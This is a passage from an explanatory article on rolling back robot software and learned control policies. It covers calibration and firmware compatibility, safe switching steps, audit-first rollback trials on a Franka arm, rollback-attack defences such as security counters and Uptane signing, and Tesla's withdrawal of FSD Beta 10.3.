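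The hardware also keeps changing while a policy is out of service. If a camera 80 centimetres above the bench has turned by 2 degrees, objects appear about 2.8 centimetres from where the old policy expects them. Restoring a full backup can cause the same error if a technician has recalibrated the camera since the backup was made, because the old calibration replaces the new one.

Losing a robot's calibration during a rollback can also make it inaccurate. In *Downgrade robot software*, a thread on the forum of the robot maker Universal Robots, Csaba asked whether swapping in an old memory card was enough to downgrade an arm. Another user replied that this had worked, but that the tool's position would be inaccurate unless the arm's calibration was also restored. Engineers therefore need to store each robot's current calibration separately from its software.

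Qin and colleagues, whose dip detector restored old versions automatically, point out that reverting an online service restores a state known to be good, whereas reverting a learned skill restores weights whose competence depends on an environment that may have changed since training. For example, a customer may have replaced a wooden bench with a steel one, and the new policy may have learned to cope with the reflections. The old policy's good record on the wooden bench is weak evidence of how it will perform on the steel one.

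A planner's notes can also be wrong for the restored policy, so Robo-COP marks its advice as unverified after rejecting an update. Restoring the old notes too would remove the misleading advice, but it would also delete anything the robot has since learned about where people keep things.

### Firmware and hardware that have moved on

Old software may not run properly on a robot with newer firmware or parts. Universal Robots' *Downgrading vs. Restoring System Backup* tells owners not to install software released before the robot's manufacturing date. Once an arm has run version 5.8 or later, owners can return to a version below 5.8 only by restoring a system backup, so those who never made one cannot go back. A post in *Downgrade robot software to a version older than the original*, another thread on the company's forum, explains that the date limit exists because newer robots can contain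 hardware or firmware that older software doesn't recognise.

Rolling back firmware can also take much longer than rolling back a policy. In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, hadiaali, who operates a small fleet of mobile robots, writes that the main software can be updated and restored remotely. But changing the firmware that handles motor control and safety still requires someone to plug in a cable, which would take a full day for thirty robots. In the replies, other robot developers recommend releasing the software and firmware as one tested pair. Otherwise, a rollback can leave the robot with an untested combination.

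### When it is safe to switch

A policy that takes over partway through a task may complete it when it shouldn't or drop what the robot is holding, as the takeover tests showed. The change of command can also jolt the arm. If the new policy is moving the gripper forward at 0.3 m/s and the old policy's first command is 0.1 m/s backward, the gripper's velocity has to change by 0.4 m/s. Making that change in one control step of 0.05 seconds takes an acceleration of 8 m/s², four times the braking rate in the earlier example of the arm and the glass.

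A safe switch therefore starts with the arm at rest and the gripper empty:

1. The robot finishes or abandons the task and puts down its load. If the new policy is too faulty to do this, a tested scripted movement or a person should do it.
2. The software confirms from the arm's own measurements that it has stopped. *Physical AI* warns that a controller can accept a request to cancel a movement while the arm is still slowing down.
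3. The software deletes any queued commands from the new policy and rejects late ones. A slow computer could otherwise deliver an action chunk after the switch.
4. Engineers restore the complete earlier configuration, keep the current calibration if it is still correct, and compare the task record with the scene.
5. The robot runs an acceptance sequence before it returns to work. This could include stopping with a load, moving a harmless object and repeating the situation that prompted the rollback.

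The acceptance sequence will reveal a wrong action scale or a misaligned camera, but it is too short to catch a rare fault.

Robot developers in hadiaali's thread follow a similar routine for firmware. One starts the new version for testing while leaving the old one as the default, so the next restart brings back the old version. The onboard computer makes the new version the default only after the tests. This works well for firmware that fails to start, but a policy that starts normally and then grasps the wrong cup needs a longer test.

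Rollback is too slow to protect someone from a moving arm. If the new version is dangerous, staff have to stop the robot before rolling it back.

### When the old version has the worse fault

A rollback can restore the fault that the update repaired. Universal Robots warns in a safety notice that an outside party could move an arm running software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 if someone has manually opened the arm's network ports. The company says this could cause serious injury or death, and tells owners to install 5.25.1 or later. An owner who returns to 5.25.0 because of a problem with 5.25.1 brings the hazard back.

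Rolling back a learned policy can also restore its old faults. Suppose version 4 of a policy hands over one knife in 100 blade first. Version 5 never does this, but drops one mug in 20. A release system that compares only success rates would restore version 4, which would break fewer mugs but could cut people's hands. It would be better to keep version 5 and withdraw the mug task, or to stop the robot. Engineers can make this choice quickly only if the release record lists the known faults of every version they might restore.

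### Keeping the record and the robot in agreement

Engineers also need to know which version a robot is running, and a crash during an update can mislead them. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a new grasping skill goes live for a trial period and the program that measures its success crashes because a timestamp lacks a time zone. The software records the update as failed but leaves the new skill in place, so an engineer who reads the record will assume that the robot is using the old skill. The robot's memory will also link later events to the wrong version, and the planner may rely on those entries long after someone has fixed the error.

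Their solution, audit-first rollback, has these steps:

1. Before changing anything, the software saves the current version's identity and prepares a routine to restore it. It also sets a deadline and prevents other updates to the same skill.
2. It activates the candidate. The robot is now in a provisional state, because the candidate is live but the record has no final entry for the update.
3. It monitors the candidate for a fixed period, 30 seconds in the production system.
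4. If the candidate passes, the software records it as promoted.
5. If an error occurs or the deadline passes, the software runs the restoring routine and only then writes the result. It writes "rolled back" if the routine worked and "failed" if the routine itself crashed.

The name "audit-first" is a little confusing, because the software writes the record last. The name means that when the record and the live version disagree, the record takes priority and the software has to change the live version to match it. If the software wrote "rolled back" before trying the restoring routine, the record would be false whenever the routine crashed.

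Qin and colleagues built the system for upgrading skills on a Franka Panda arm. They injected errors at twelve points in the code, with 50 trials per point, and compared it with a version that skipped the restoring routine:

| Where the error occurred | Record correct, audit-first | Record correct, no restoring routine | Version left live by audit-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the candidate's success | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Old |
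| Restoring the old version | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | New |
| Writing the record | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Old |

The record was correct in all 600 audit-first trials, but the rollback restored the old version in only 400. In the other 200, the restoring routine crashed, and the record showed that a person had to fix the problem. Until then, the robot still has the new version, so it should not keep working.

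The comparison version's zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because it never tried to restore the old version. The researchers acknowledge that its failures followed from its design. The trials mainly show that the audit-first code worked as intended. With the monitoring period cut to 0.3 seconds, the whole process took at most 335 milliseconds in 95 percent of trials.

All 1,200 trials ran inside a single software process and did not test arm motion, so they provide no evidence about switching versions on a robot that is moving or holding something. The method also can't handle a power cut or a forced shutdown halfway through a rollback, because the code that catches errors stops too. Qin and colleagues suggest saving each intended change to disk so the software can finish the rollback after a restart, but they have not built this.

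They also propose a version for fleets, in which a coordinator approves an update only if every controller reports a successful trial. If one fails or doesn't respond in time, the others roll back. They have not tested this either. If the coordinator crashes, a robot could run an unapproved update past the deadline, because a controller that passes its trial keeps the update live while it waits for a decision.

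### Why security engineers block old versions

The old software versions that safety teams want to keep available are also useful to attackers. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, describes a rollback attack in which someone offers a device an obsolete version of its software. If the device can't tell that the version is obsolete, it installs the software, and the attacker can exploit flaws that later releases had fixed. For example, forcing a Universal Robots arm with an open port back to version 5.25.0 might let an attacker move the arm.

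Many devices check the age of their software when they start up. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a design from the chip company Arm that uses a security counter, a number separate from the version number. Developers raise it only when a release repairs a security flaw. The start-up program rejects any software whose counter is lower than the current software's. The most secure devices store this value in hardware that can only count upwards.

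Suppose versions 7 and 8 of a robot's software have a counter of 3, and version 9, which repairs a security flaw, has a counter of 4. A robot running version 8 can return to version 7. After it installs version 9 and the stored value rises to 4, it will refuse both older versions. If the device supports rollback, Ban recommends raising the stored value only after the new software passes a health check, so that a failed update does not prevent a return to the older version.

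Apertis, a Linux system for embedded devices, similarly recommends allowing rollback only until someone confirms that the new version works. This is a sensible compromise for software that fails immediately, but it is less useful for a manipulation policy whose fault appears after three weeks, because by then the robot has confirmed the update and blocked the old version.

### Authorising a return

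Signed metadata can allow a device to return to an earlier version without letting attackers install any old version they choose. The metadata lists the approved software and carries a digital signature that the device can verify. Uptane, a framework for secure vehicle updates, uses two repositories. One holds the approved software and its signed metadata, and the other, called the Director, chooses what each vehicle installs. A vehicle rejects metadata with a lower version number than the last, and software with a lower release counter.

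Uptane advises manufacturers against making rollbacks easy by never raising the release counters, because an attacker who broke into the Director could then install any compatible old version. Its preferred method is to raise the counter whenever vehicles must not go back to an earlier version. If the manufacturer later needs an old version, it issues new metadata that gives that version a higher counter. This requires signing keys that the manufacturer keeps offline, so someone who controls only the Director can't authorise the rollback. It also makes a rollback slower, because staff have to fetch and use those keys during an incident.

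Counters also need protection against false increases. The Update Framework warns that an attacker who raises a version number to its maximum could stop a device from accepting any later update. On a robot, this could block an urgent safety repair.

A vendor can also release the old weights under a new number. Suppose release 9 has a good policy, and release 10 fixes a security flaw but has a faulty policy. The vendor can combine the release 9 policy with the release 10 security fix, sign the result as release 11 and give it the same security counter as release 10. Robots will accept it as an ordinary update. But nobody has run this combination before, so it needs its own compatibility checks and physical tests. A vendor that prepares such a package alongside every update will not have to start these tests during an emergency.

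If developers raise the security counter only for security flaws, a robot can still return to a dangerous old policy, such as one that passes knives blade first. They could also raise the counter for serious safety repairs and keep Uptane's offline signing for the rare case in which the old version is still better.

### Tesla's withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, documents a rollback of learned control software in cars. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released an update to cars testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software. When a car woke from certain standby modes, a communication fault between two chips made its video networks run less consistently. The car could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles, give false collision warnings and brake suddenly.

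Customers began reporting this the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, Tesla switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier software, or did both. Elon Musk said Tesla was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily" (NDTV, 2021). According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers*, Tesla sent out its regular production software, so some cars may have lost the beta features altogether.

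By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a repair. They tested it overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning. Installing it restored the cars' warnings and emergency braking. Tesla's first filing, on 29 October, listed 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which had the repaired software. The final count was 11,728 cars, all repaired by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

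The rollback was therefore temporary, lasting about a day for many cars, and a newer version provided the lasting repair. Switching off emergency braking prevented false alarms but also removed a function that might have prevented a real collision. A car's driver can still brake, but a robot arm working near people may have nobody in that role, so its owner should stop it rather than run it without a safety function.

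Tesla had already delayed version 10.3 after internal tests found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Pulled The Latest FSD Beta From Owners' Cars Today*. The version it then released still had the braking fault, which depended on the car waking from a particular mode. A test for a similar fault in a robot arm would start the new policy after an overnight standby as well as after a normal restart.

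Version 10.2 also had a fault, an optional "rolling stop" setting that had been in FSD Beta since October 2020 and let cars pass through some all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. In January 2022, Tesla decided to recall the software and disable the setting, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no collisions that the setting had caused. Both 10.2 and 10.3 were affected, so going back to 10.2 could remove the false braking but not the rolling stops.
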